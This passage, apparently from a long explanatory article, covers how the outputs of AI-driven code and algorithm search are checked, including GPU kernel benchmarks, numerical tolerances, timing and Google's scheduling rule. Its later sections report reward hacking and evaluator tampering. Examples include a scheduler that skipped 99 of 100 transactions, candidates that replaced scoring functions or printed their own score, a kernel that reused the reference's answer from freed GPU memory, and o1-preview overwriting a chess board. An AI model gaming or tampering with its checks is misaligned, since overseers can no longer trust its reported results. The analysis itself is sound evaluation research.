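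This guarantee is much stronger than the 3/n bound because the randomness is in the check rather than the inputs. It holds for every A and B and for any program, no matter how many candidates the search tried, provided the program cannot predict w. When a check fails, the system can recompute the product with a trusted method.

Computers round their results, so Cw and A(Bw) differ slightly even when C is correct, and the check needs a tolerance. Ji and colleagues replace the zeros and ones with normally distributed random numbers. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product would then pass with probability zero. With rounding, large errors are still very unlikely to pass, but errors close to the tolerance may. A bigger limitation is that many tasks have no known check that takes so much less computation than the task itself.

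### Comparing a kernel with its reference program

People who search for faster kernels rely mostly on tests. The standard benchmark, KernelBench, has 250 problems, each with a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. The evaluator runs the candidate and the reference on the same random inputs, checks that their outputs agree closely enough, and times both. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) reports that KernelBench draws five random inputs. By the exact formula above, five passes exclude only failure rates above 45%.

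*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) reports bugs in 600 (8.6%) of 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed KernelBench's test. The true share is probably higher, because the paper's tool, DIRIGO, ran out of time or lacked a needed feature on 3,047 of the kernels. Of the 600, 374 break the rules of GPU programming, for example through data races, and may still give the right answer on most runs. The other 226 compute something different from the reference. For each of these 226, Biberstein and colleagues produced an input on which the original kernel gave a clearly wrong result.

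One of the bugs could go undetected in almost any number of random tests. The task includes adding up 64 values and applying GELU, a function that is almost zero for inputs below about −3. A loop in the kernel stops one step early, so the kernel adds up only 32 of them. With the benchmark's random inputs, the full sum and the partial sum are both so negative that GELU returns nearly zero for both. The error would exceed the tolerance of 0.01 only if the partial sum rose above about −2.7, and in 400,000 simulated outputs it never rose above −3.7. More random tests would tighten the bound on the failure rate only for inputs like these, and someone whose data had larger positive values could get wrong answers constantly.

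DIRIGO finds such bugs by choosing one position in the output and using a solver to check whether any input would make the two programs differ there. Checking the first position was enough to expose 218 of the 226 wrong computations. But to prove a kernel correct, DIRIGO has to check every position. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that this would take less than an hour for 58% of the kernels in which they found no bug, and up to seven years for the slowest.

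DIRIGO and Volta treat the numbers in a program as exact, so neither can detect wrong answers caused by rounding. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) addresses this with proofs about the rounded values.

### Numerical tolerance

A correct kernel rarely reproduces its reference to the last digit. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Fast kernels split long sums among many threads, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Evaluators usually accept an output if

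|candidate − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|,

where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one.

An error tolerance makes sense only in relation to the size of the outputs. One KernelBench problem uses softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. The rows have 393,216 entries, so a typical output is about 0.0000025. At the benchmark's tolerance of 0.01 for 16-bit numbers, an all-zero output passes. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) report in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that 4 of the 60 problems they used had this flaw. One of their own softmax kernels produced rows that summed to 384, passed the test, and counted as their best result for two days. They now divide the error by the size of the whole correct output, so that an all-zero output has an error of 100%. They also check known properties of the answer,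 such as row sums.

A stricter tolerance can reject legitimate kernels and raise the measured average speed. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a stricter version of the benchmark from Meta and Stanford, tested kernels by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at two tolerances. At 0.001, the model solved 99% of the single-operation problems, and its correct kernels ran on average at 0.90 times PyTorch's speed. At 0.0001, the same set of kernels solved 83%, and the average speed rose to 1.25 times PyTorch's. The stricter setting mostly removed kernels that add up very long lists, in which legitimate rounding errors can exceed 0.0001, and these tended to be slow. Whether GPT-5.5 appeared to beat PyTorch on these problems therefore depended on the tolerance.

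For kernels that use very short number formats, *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) requires only that a fixed share of the outputs fall within the usual error limits. This avoids loosening those limits for every output, but the rule alone does not restrict how wrong the remaining outputs can be.

### Input shapes

KernelBench fixes the shape of each input. Sarkar collected 15 correct kernels and 9 with planted bugs, all of which pass a test with one shape and a loose tolerance. Varying the shapes and comparing the outputs with a more precise reference caught all 9 and rejected none of the correct ones.

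One of the planted bugs was in a softmax kernel that loads each row in fixed-size blocks and fills any spare places with 0. It should fill them with −∞, which softmax turns into a contribution of zero. A row of 256 entries leaves no spare places, so the bug has no effect, but a row of 3 entries leaves some. The kernel passed all 10 tests with regular shapes and failed 6 of 10 with deliberately awkward shapes. Sarkar planted the bugs, basing them on known mistakes of language models, so the experiment shows what a one-shape test can miss but doesn't measure how often such bugs occur.

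Zhang and colleagues nevertheless keep the shapes fixed deliberately. If the number of channels is always 64, the compiler can write out all 64 steps of a loop and keep the intermediate values in the processor's fastest memory. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel of this kind that ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Testing it with 65 channels would penalize a standard optimization. Both positions are reasonable because the two tests support different claims. A kernel that passes at one shape is a candidate for use at that shape, and the program that calls it can check the dimensions and use the reference for other shapes.

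### Timing

Measurements of a program's speed vary because a GPU changes its clock speed with temperature and load, and because a second run may be faster if its data are already in the cache, a small, fast memory. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) warms up the GPU with 20 untimed calls, then takes the median of 120 timed calls, clearing the cache before each. It does not lock the clock speed, so it reports only ratios between programs timed back to back. Its results from several GPUs working in parallel were within 0.8% of those from one GPU working alone. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) checks that the clock speed is locked, and *FlashInfer-Bench* reserves the GPU so that other jobs cannot interfere.

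Timing errors can create false speed-ups or hide real ones, even when no kernel interferes with the timer. Three of the speed-ups that Agarwal and colleagues recorded disappeared when they remeasured them in a separate process. In another case, their timing code paused between trials, which caused the GPU to lower its clock speed, and they wrongly withdrew a genuine result.

Timing one kernel accurately does not show how much faster the whole application becomes. If an operation takes up a fraction s of the running time and becomes σ times as fast, the total time falls by a fraction s(1 − 1/σ). The median speed-up that Agarwal and colleagues verified was 1.235, which would reduce the total time by 0.6% if the operation took up 3% of it. They estimate realistic savings of about 1.3% for a language model with 70 billion parameters, which already spends most of its time in highly optimized code,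 and 8.6% for a recommendation system.

### KernelBench-Verified

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported results for seven models: GPT-5.5, three of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Each model wrote five kernels per problem, and the fastest correct one counted. To be correct, a kernel had to pass hidden tests with four versions of the inputs: the originals, and copies multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The original inputs usually lie between 0 and 1, so the standard test can miss mistakes with negative or larger numbers. One GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which loses accuracy when the two are nearly equal. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 on the tripled ones.

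Zhang and colleagues also compared the kernels with a faster configuration of PyTorch. Recent Nvidia GPUs have circuits that multiply 32-bit matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and PyTorch uses them if the user changes one setting. KernelBench had timed PyTorch with the setting off, so a kernel could look fast just by using those circuits. With the setting on and the hidden tests in place, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed. The other six models averaged between 0.47 and 0.80, and none of the seven matched PyTorch on average at any of the three difficulty levels. These averages are geometric means over the problems that each model solved.

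The hidden tests had the most effect on single operations, where they lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the PyTorch setting then lowered it to 0.90. On chains of several operations, the PyTorch setting alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85.

The kernels can be useful even with an average below 1, because GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems and a user can keep whichever program is faster for each one. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on chains of operations with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default. The models received no feedback between attempts, so these figures do not measure what a search could achieve by timing and revising kernels.

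The score had not included memory use. Of the correct kernels from GPT-5.5, the best model, 28% raised peak memory use, the most memory the program reserves at any moment. Its kernels used less memory on 82% of the single-operation problems but on only 36% of those with a complete neural network. A kernel that doubles the speed but triples the memory may not fit on the GPU alongside everything else, and a search guided only by speed does not penalize the extra memory.

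Even the stricter tests let some wrong kernels through. Two language models reviewed the code of 453 kernels that had passed the tests and run faster than PyTorch. Six were flagged by both, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed that four of these were wrong or took improper shortcuts. One of the four, written by Kimi K2.6, averages an error measure over a table of about a billion entries but multiplies each entry by the label for its row instead of its column. On random data this mistake barely changes the average, even when the inputs are tripled, shrunk or negated. More than four of the 453 kernels are probably faulty, because each model also flagged kernels that the other accepted.

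### From a simulator to Google's data centres

A kernel benchmark runs the candidate on real hardware, but researchers often use a simulator, a program that imitates the real system, to evaluate rules for scheduling jobs or routing network traffic. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Barbarians at the Gate* that the real system's code is often too long for a language model to process at once, and that a simulation can run orders of magnitude faster. Each of their searches took a few hours and cost at most several tens of dollars.

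Cheng and colleagues argue that such problems suit automated search because one can verify an improvement by running the system on representative workloads. This is persuasive when the evaluator runs the system itself. When it uses a simulator, the conclusion also depends on how faithfully the simulator imitates the system, and they acknowledge that a faithful yet inexpensive simulator of a complex system is hard to build. More runs do not make a simulator more faithful, because if it leaves out a delay that occurs in the real system, every run will leave it out.

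The scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres went through both stages. Every job needs some processor capacity and some memory. When a machine runs out of one, it can accept no more jobs, and whatever remains of the other is stranded. For each machine that could take a waiting job, let c be the processor capacity that the job needs divided by the capacity that is free, and let m be the same ratio for memory. Novikov and colleagues give the rule as

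priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Google's scheduler, Borg, prefers the machine with the highest priority, among other objectives.

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c = m, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use equal shares of the free cores and free memory. For a job that needs 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, a machine with 16 cores and 32 gigabytes free gets a priority of −2.5. A machine with 8 cores and 64 gigabytes free gets −4.875, because the job would take half of its free cores but only an eighth of its free memory.

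The rule cannot send a job to a machine without room for it, and this needs no test, because Borg first determines which machines can run the job and the rule only ranks those. A poor rule could still waste capacity, so the savings have to be measured. After the search in the simulator, Novikov and colleagues tested the finished rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It did better than the rule in production, and Google introduced it across all its data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the introduction confirmed the simulator's results, and the figure of 0.7% of computing capacity comes from those measurements. In May 2025 they also reported that the rule had been in production for over a year.

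Production data remove the two main doubts about the simulated score. They cover the jobs the rule is meant to handle, including kinds that did not exist when the search ended, and they come from the real system, which includes whatever the simulator left out. A year of use also covers changes in demand that a few snapshots could miss. Google runs its own data centres on the rule, which is further evidence that its engineers trust the result.

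People outside Google can examine the formula but cannot check the 0.7% figure, because the workloads, simulator and production measurements are all private. The published account gives no margin of error or explanation of how Google estimated what the old rule would have stranded over the same period. If engineers compared the weeks before and after the change, new machines or a different mix of jobs could account for part of the gain. Running the two rules side by side on similar groups of machines would largely avoid this problem. Outsiders could try the formula on other companies' published workloads, but Novikov and colleagues describe it as tailored to Google's, so a different result would not refute the claim. Google could answer most of these questions without releasing any workloads, by describing how it made the comparison and how much the gain varied.

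## High scores from incomplete checks

An *incomplete check* leaves out one of the task's requirements, so an invalid output can pass on every input. Adding more inputs improves a test that covers too few, but it does not fix an incomplete check. Violating the unchecked requirement may be the easiest way to a high score.

### What reward hacking means

*Reward hacking* is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the task, so E(x) is high but V(x) is low. The name comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving its actions numerical rewards. In a well-known example from 2016, a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The general observation that optimizing a stand-in for a goal tends to produce perverse results is older, and is usually called Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper by the economist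 Charles Goodhart.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Written with E and V, an evaluator is hackable if some two candidates x and y satisfy

E(x) > E(y) and V(x) < V(y).

Moving from y to x then raises the score and makes the result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. Its score is the number of clean rooms. This score is safe because even the two least valuable rooms are together worth more than the kitchen (2.5 against 2). If the kitchen is worth 3, the score becomes hackable, because the robot gets 2 points for the attic and bedroom and only 1 for the kitchen, although the owner would rather have the kitchen clean.

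The problem is worse if the robot can act at random. In the first house, cleaning the bedroom for certain scores 1 and is worth 1.5, while cleaning the kitchen with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 on average but is worth 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such random behaviours, an evaluator is hackable unless it ranks them exactly as V does or one of the two measures is constant. For a finite set of behaviours, there is always a safe evaluator that is neither constant nor a copy of V's ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result with a small correction. The finite case is closer to a search over programs, which submits only finitely many candidates. But the theorem shows only that a safe evaluator exists, so the one somebody actually wrote may still be hackable.

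This definition describes evaluators but doesn't determine whether a particular candidate has hacked one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts behaviour optimized for the score as reward hacking if its true value is lower than a baseline's. In a search for algorithms, the obvious baseline is the starting program.

### A scheduler that skipped 99 of 100 transactions

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together. Transactions that touch the same data may have to wait for each other, so the order in which they run affects how long they take. One common benchmark task gives a program 100 transactions and asks for an order that finishes them quickly. The time until the last one finishes is the makespan, and the score is

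10⁶ / (1 + makespan).

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM Research, tested three search systems on this task, with 40 runs per system and 200 candidates per run. The evaluator checked that the returned list had no repeated transactions, but not that it included all 100, so a list with one entry would pass this check.

The best program from each system, over three workloads with 300 transactions in total, did as follows:

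| System | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 | 46 | 21,277 |

AdaEvolve's program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. It scored almost five times as much as EvoX's program, the only one of the three that scheduled all of them. By the baseline standard, this is a clear case of reward hacking, because any starting program that schedules every transaction, however slowly, is more useful.

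OpenEvolve's program completed two workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third, which put its score 13% above EvoX's. This kind of failure is probably more dangerous than one that produces a score several times higher than any earlier result, because a 13% gain looks like ordinary progress and invites less suspicion. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report a score of 4,651 for AgentDiscover on what appears to be the same task. They used a stronger model, so the result may well be valid, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether the schedule was complete.

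Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction exploit. If someone picks k of those runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the two is

1 − (40 − k)(39 − k) / (40 × 39).

For k = 3, as many runs as most papers in this field report, this comes to about 15%. A team that did three runs would therefore probably have missed the flaw and had no reason to doubt the evaluator. The two exploits still distorted AdaEvolve's average. Its mean score over all 40 runs was 4,766, but if both exploits scored about 21,277, the other 38 runs averaged only about 3,900. Oved and colleagues kept the invalid programs in their ranking of the three systems so that it could be compared with earlier work, and they point out that the ranking partly reflects how many transactions each program dropped.

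### Mistakes, overfitting and intent

An evaluator can also accept a program whose error doesn't improve its score. The Kimi K2.6 kernel that multiplied by the wrong label is an example, because a corrected version would probably have run about as fast. Repairing the output and scoring it again can show whether the score depends on the error. The scheduler's score does, since putting back the 99 missing transactions would eliminate its advantage. Some errors are harder to classify. A kernel that adds up 32 values instead of 64 appears to contain an ordinary bug, but it also does less work, and a search that rewards speed might keep it for that reason.

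Overfitting is a different problem. An overfitted program does the task on the inputs used in the search but does it worse on others, so testing on held-out data will reveal the flaw. Such testing would not have caught the scheduler, which can skip 99 transactions in any workload. Oved and colleagues re-evaluated the best program of each run, because the workloads are random and a program can score well on a single draw by luck. The exploit still ranked first because the second evaluation omitted the same check as the first.

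None of this requires the program or the model to intend anything. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search was meant to design an oscillating circuit. The winning circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. The search only varied circuits and kept the better ones. It could not represent a radio signal or plan to use one. The formal definition accordingly makes no assumption about how a search gets from one candidate to the next.

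A language model can produce an exploit by accident in the same way. It might write a bug that loses some transactions, and the high score would then make that program a likely parent for later ones. A coding agent could also discover the gap by reading the evaluator or noticing that shorter outputs score better, and then exploit it deliberately. Its instructions may encourage this. AgentDiscover gives its agent a target score and tells it that "beating it, preferably by a clear margin, is what this run is for." An agent that takes this literally could consider itself free to violate a requirement that the evaluator doesn't check.

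A schedule with one transaction is useless whether or not the agent exploited the flaw intentionally, but intent affects how quickly a search finds a flaw and what people conclude about the model. Intent can't be determined from the score, but other records might reveal it. AgentDiscover's agent has to predict each candidate's score before submitting it, and the system stores the prediction with the agent's reasoning. If an agent predicted a record score for an obviously incomplete output, that would be good evidence that it understood the flaw. A prediction far below the actual score would suggest an accident.

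### Outputs that have little to do with the input

Two of the evaluators that Farahbakhsh and colleagues had to correct had similar gaps. The first was for a signal-processing task in which a program has to remove noise from a signal. The score rises with the output's smoothness and its correlation with the target, but the evaluator did not check the output's length. One candidate returned only two samples. Two samples cannot change direction, so they count as perfectly smooth, and a near-perfect correlation is easy to get because any two points lie on a straight line. This output scored 0.9259, while the exact clean signal, the best possible answer, scores 0.727.

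Enforcing the length removes the exploit but leaves a second problem. The metric penalizes oscillations, including those in the clean signal, so an output that is too smooth can still score higher than the clean signal. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept the metric so that scores would remain comparable with earlier ones. On the corrected evaluator, the five systems they compared scored between 0.7286 and 0.7948, all above the clean signal's 0.727. This meets the formal definition of hackability, with the clean signal as y. The order of the five systems on this task therefore means little, because above 0.727 a higher score cannot mean a closer match to the clean signal.

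The other task, LLM-SQL, concerns tables that a language model reads row by row. If a row begins with the same text as the one before, the model can reuse part of its earlier computation, so a good program reorders the table to make neighbouring rows begin alike. The evaluator measured how much text could be reused but did not check that the output was a rearrangement of the original rows. One candidate program discarded the table and returned a single long row repeated many times. Every row after the first matched the previous one completely, so the program scored 0.994, compared with 0.737 for the best valid reordering.

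The evaluators for the scheduler, the two samples and the repeated row all had the same flaw. Each checked whether the output was a list without repeats, a smooth sequence or a readable table, but did not compare it with the input. This mistake is easy to make because testing an evaluator on legitimate programs never reveals it. The evaluator will still rank those programs sensibly.

### Conditions checked only at some points

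Some requirements apply to infinitely many points, so whoever writes the evaluator has to choose which points to check. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited incomplete checks, for instance when a function had to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at selected points.

A function can pass a check at every grid point and still be negative between them. For example, f(x) = x(x − 1) is zero or positive at every whole number, but f(1/2) = −1/4. A finer grid reduces the error without removing it. If the points are a distance h apart and the function's second derivative never exceeds M in size, the function can fall at most Mh²/8 below the smaller of its values at two neighbouring points. In the example, M = 2 and h = 1, which gives exactly 1/4. An evaluator that requires f to be at least Mh²/8 at every grid point therefore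 guarantees that f is never negative between them. Without a known bound on the second derivative, there is no such guarantee, because a candidate could always dip more sharply between the points.

Georgiev and colleagues ran into this on the first problem they tried. The goal was to make the smallest overlap between a function and its shifted copies as large as possible, relative to the function's total size. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the necessary integrals numerically. Each time, the search eventually produced a highly irregular function whose integrals were estimated so badly that it got an impossibly high score. These scores were clearly wrong because mathematicians had already proved that the answer is at most 0.411. On several related problems, the team later allowed only functions made of steps of fixed width, which cannot vary irregularly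 between sample points, and improved the known bounds.

Another problem was to find how few triangles a large network can have for a given number of links. Edge density is the fraction of pairs of nodes that are linked, and triangle density is the fraction of triples that are fully linked. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each of which gave one point on a graph of triangle density against edge density. The evaluator connected the points with straight lines and scored the area underneath, where less was better. The points were all valid, but connecting them with straight lines was an error.

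The search soon reported an area smaller than the theoretical minimum. The true curve bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line between two valid points can run below it. For example, a network of two equal groups, with each node linked to every node outside its own group and none inside it, has edge density 1/2 and no triangles. The same construction with three groups has edge density 2/3 and triangle density 2/9. The midpoint of the line between these points has edge density 7/12 and triangle density 0.111, but the known formula gives a minimum triangle density of about 0.119 for large networks with that edge density.

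Georgiev and colleagues repaired the score using the fact that the true curve never falls as edge density increases and never has a slope above 3. From each point they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve cannot lie above any of these lines. At edge density 7/12, the two networks above now give 0.222, which is far too high but still a valid upper bound, and adding more networks lowers it. With this score the search converged on the correct curve. Unlike the earlier straight lines, which could err in the candidate's favour, the new lines can only err against it, so a better score always requires better networks.

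Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians, mentions two further kinds of exploit in a blog post reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*: degenerate solutions and overly lenient scoring of approximate ones. In one problem prone to degenerate solutions, the goal is to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at equal distance from it. Crowding corners together makes many distances nearly equal without solving the problem. The evaluator divided the error by the square of the shortest side's length so that crowding made the error larger.

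### When breaking a constraint pays

Rejecting every invalid candidate gives the search no information about which ones came close. Many evaluators therefore subtract a penalty instead, and return

Score − w × Penalty,

where w is the weight of the penalty. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, warns that the search may then discover that ignoring the constraint gives a higher total. Its first remedy is to increase the weight substantially.

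In a tiling problem from Georgiev and colleagues, the aim is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid so that no tiles overlap and every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. Their evaluator gave each arrangement a penalty equal to the number of tiles, plus 1 for every uncovered square too many or too few in each row and column. Any overlap made the penalty infinite. With n = 36, the best valid tiling uses 45 tiles, so its penalty is 45. A single tile over the whole grid leaves all 36 rows and 36 columns without their uncovered square, so its penalty is higher, at 1 + 72 = 73. If the evaluator had added only half as much for each missing square, the single tile's penalty would have been 37, lower than that of any valid tiling.

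The circles show how large a weight has to be. Take the packing based on a five-by-five grid, whose radii sum to 2.5414, and let the penalty be the total depth of all overlaps and of all crossings of the square's sides. Now enlarge the 25 big circles by δ. Their radii gain 25δ in total. Each of the 40 neighbouring pairs overlaps by 2δ, circles cross the sides in 20 places by δ, and the small circle overlaps its four neighbours by δ each, which makes a penalty of 104δ. The evaluator returns

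2.5414 + 25δ − 104wδ.

Cheating raises the total whenever w is below 25/104, or about 0.24. With w = 0.1 and δ = 0.04, the total is about 3.125, above the limit of 2.877 for any valid packing.

A penalty weight of 26 is enough to ensure that no invalid arrangement scores higher than the best valid one. If the deepest violation is d, the penalty before weighting is at least d, so the evaluator returns at most S − 26d, where S is the sum of the radii. Shrinking the circles by d, as before, gives a valid packing whose radii sum to at least S − 26d.

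This guarantee depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose the evaluator squares each violation before adding them up, which is common because it gives a smoother function. The enlargement still gains 25δ, but the penalty is now only 184wδ², so a small enough δ raises the score at any weight. Even with w = 1,000, the best δ is about 0.00007 and the net gain is about 0.00085. That is more than 80 times the margin by which the circle-packing record improved in July 2026.

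### Whether more search means more exploitation

It seems natural to conclude that a longer search is more likely to end in an exploit. The argument relies on three premises:

1. Some candidate that fails the task scores higher than the honest candidates the search will find.
2. Each further run, or each further candidate, has a real chance of finding one.
3. People accept the highest score without examining the program behind it.

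If each run independently finds an exploit with probability q, the chance that at least one of k runs finds one is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. When q is 5%, that chance is 14% for three runs and 87% for 40.

The first premise often holds, but not always. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who deliberately built imperfect reward functions for nine settings and observed reward hacking in five. A larger search makes the premise more likely to hold, because adding candidates can create a pair that the evaluator ranks in the wrong order but can never remove one. An evaluator that ranked the first thousand candidates correctly may fail on later ones. In some of the experiments that Skalse and colleagues describe, the true reward rose with the score for a while, then suddenly collapsed, so an evaluator's accuracy early in a search is weak evidence that it will stay accurate.

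The evidence for the second premise is mixed, because it depends on the kind of search added. On the transaction task, running AdaEvolve more times exposed the flaw, but making each run longer did not. Its results peaked at 40 candidates per run, and the remaining 160 added nothing. The search system may also matter, since none of EvoX's 40 runs produced a winning exploit. But a system with AdaEvolve's 5% rate would also find none in 40 runs about 13% of the time, so this difference could be chance.

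Oved and colleagues conclude from their 40 runs that a large search also tests the evaluator. This is true if someone inspects the winning program, as they did. In that case the third premise fails, and more search makes the flaw easier to find and correct. Their conclusion is much less reassuring for modest exploits such as OpenEvolve's, because nobody would single them out by their scores.

An exact check can make the argument's first premise false. No false 48-multiplication scheme satisfies all 4,096 equations, so a search can't find one however many candidates it tries. The circle evaluator with a tolerance of d is almost as safe, because a search can gain at most 26d from overlaps. But an exact check must also test the right property. The scheduler's validity check used no sampling or rounding and determined with certainty whether a list contained repeats, but it needed to determine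 whether the list contained each of the 100 transactions exactly once.

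## Tampering with the score and leaked answers

Even an evaluator that checks every requirement of the task can produce a worthless score. *Tampering* means that a candidate changes or bypasses the code that scores it. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to beat a strong chess program and sometimes overwrote the board or replaced its opponent's program. *Leakage* means that hidden evaluation data, such as test inputs or correct answers, reach the candidate or the agent that writes it.

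Tampering and leaked answers both differ from an incomplete check. So far, E(x) has stood for both the number that the evaluator's code is written to compute and the number that the system stores. From here on, E(x) is only the first, and R(x) is the stored number. With an incomplete check, R(x) = E(x), but E omits something that matters to V. For example, the program that skipped 99 of 100 transactions received the score that the formula assigns to its makespan. With tampering, R(x) differs from E(x), so even a perfect scoring rule gives no protection. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise requires scoring functions in tests of AI models both to capture the evaluator's intent and to resist subversion by the model.

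Leakage leaves R and E equal. Suppose the evaluator scores a candidate on hidden data D, but its users care about data that do not exist yet. The score is a fair estimate of future performance only if the candidate's author did not know D. A candidate that contains the right answers for D achieves its score on D but may be useless on other data.

The harm from leaked answers therefore depends on what is being claimed. If a program copies two factors of a 300-digit number from a hidden file, multiplying them still proves that they are factors, and the copying undermines only the claim that the search discovered them. But if a program has to handle future inputs, a good score on tests whose answers leaked is no longer evidence that it works.

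### Candidates that write their own score

Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that candidates could tamper with the evaluators of four tasks, usually because the candidate ran in the same process as the scoring code. A process is a running program with its own memory, and in Python, any code in a process can replace functions that other code there is about to call. The evaluator for the signal-processing task used a library function to compute the correlation between the output and the target. A correlation can never exceed 1, but one candidate replaced this function with one that always returned a billion, and received a score of 200 million. Another candidate printed a line giving its own score as a billion and exited, and the evaluator reported that number.

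Nobody would believe these scores, but a candidate with the same access could just as easily report 0.80, slightly above the best legitimate result of 0.7948.

The table-reordering task had a less obvious vulnerability. Its evaluator loaded the candidate's table from a file in Python's "pickle" format, and loading such a file can run code chosen by whoever made it. The candidate's code could therefore run inside the scoring process. Farahbakhsh and colleagues now run each candidate separately, accept only its proposed solution in a few permitted data types, and compute the score in a process that never runs the candidate's code.

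This separation works well when the result is a table or a signal that one process can pass to another. It is harder to achieve when the score is a running time, because the evaluator has to measure the candidate while it runs.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known failure of this kind involved the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in February 2025. The system used language models and an evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system's kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 problems. The median speed-up on those 186 was 1.52 times, and a few operations ran at least 50 times as fast. The company claimed gains of 10 to 100 times for common operations, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer"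 Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025). It also released more than 17,000 kernels that had passed its checks, so outsiders could run them.

Within days, outside tests showed that one of the supposedly faster kernels was about three times slower than PyTorch. A Twitter user called main_horse helped the company work out that the search had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code.

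Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, describes this kind of exploit. An evaluator may run the PyTorch reference first, which writes the correct answer into a block of GPU memory. When the program no longer needs the block, the memory manager makes it available again, usually without erasing it. The candidate then requests a block of the same size for its own output and may receive the same one. If it does, the candidate can compute nothing and still return the reference's answer, which passes the correctness check with a runtime near zero.

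This is closer to leakage than to tampering, because the comparison works as written and the candidate returns the evaluator's own answer. Overwriting the block before the candidate runs would remove the flaw without affecting a correct kernel, which writes every value of its output anyway.

By 24 February, Sakana AI had acknowledged the exploit, apologized and promised to revise the paper. In a statement that Halfacree reproduces, the company said that the exploit avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases" and that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The wording in a version of the paper that credits main_horse is "in a small percentage of cases". Neither gives a count, and that version still reports the median of 1.52 and the speed-ups of 50 or more. If the percentage was small, the median may be nearly right, because a few false values barely move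 a median. The largest speed-ups are much less trustworthy, since a kernel that does no work will rank near the top for speed.

### What robust-kbench removed

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues introduced a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They first ran a newer version of their system on 200 KernelBench problems to compare it with the kernel-writing model from *Kevin* (2025). The average speed-up was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 after they excluded nearly 90 problems they considered flawed.

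They excluded a problem if, for instance, its outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors can hide a wrong answer, or if its outputs barely changed with the input. The most common reason for exclusion, by far, was that the problem's PyTorch reference did unnecessary work, which they used a language model to identify.

The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore does not measure how much of the gain came from cheating. Lange and colleagues give two kernels as examples of exploits, with speed-ups of 51 and 124, but neither appears to tamper with anything. The first multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by an ordinary one. Each row of the result is a row of the second matrix times a single number, so n × n matrices need only n² multiplications. The reference performs about n³, most of them by zero. The kernel's method is valid for every input, and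 its advantage comes from a wasteful baseline. Diagonal matrices also produced one of the largest gains in the February announcement, a speed-up of about 57, which may well have been a real gain over a poor baseline.

The second kernel solves a problem that ends by applying softmax to one number at a time. Softmax outputs sum to 1, so each result is 1 whatever the input, and the kernel just writes that constant. Its answer is correct, but a fast way to compute a constant isn't useful. If 3.13 is an ordinary mean over 200 problems, this kernel contributes about 0.62 to it.

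The new benchmark tests each kernel with several input shapes and sets of initial values, so a kernel can't pass by hard-coding the answer for one configuration. It also measures running time in more than one way. On its tasks, the system's best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. The tasks differ from those used in February, so this result does not refute any particular claim made then, but a speedup of 2.5 times is far more believable than one of 10 to 100 times.

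### Ways to mislead a timer

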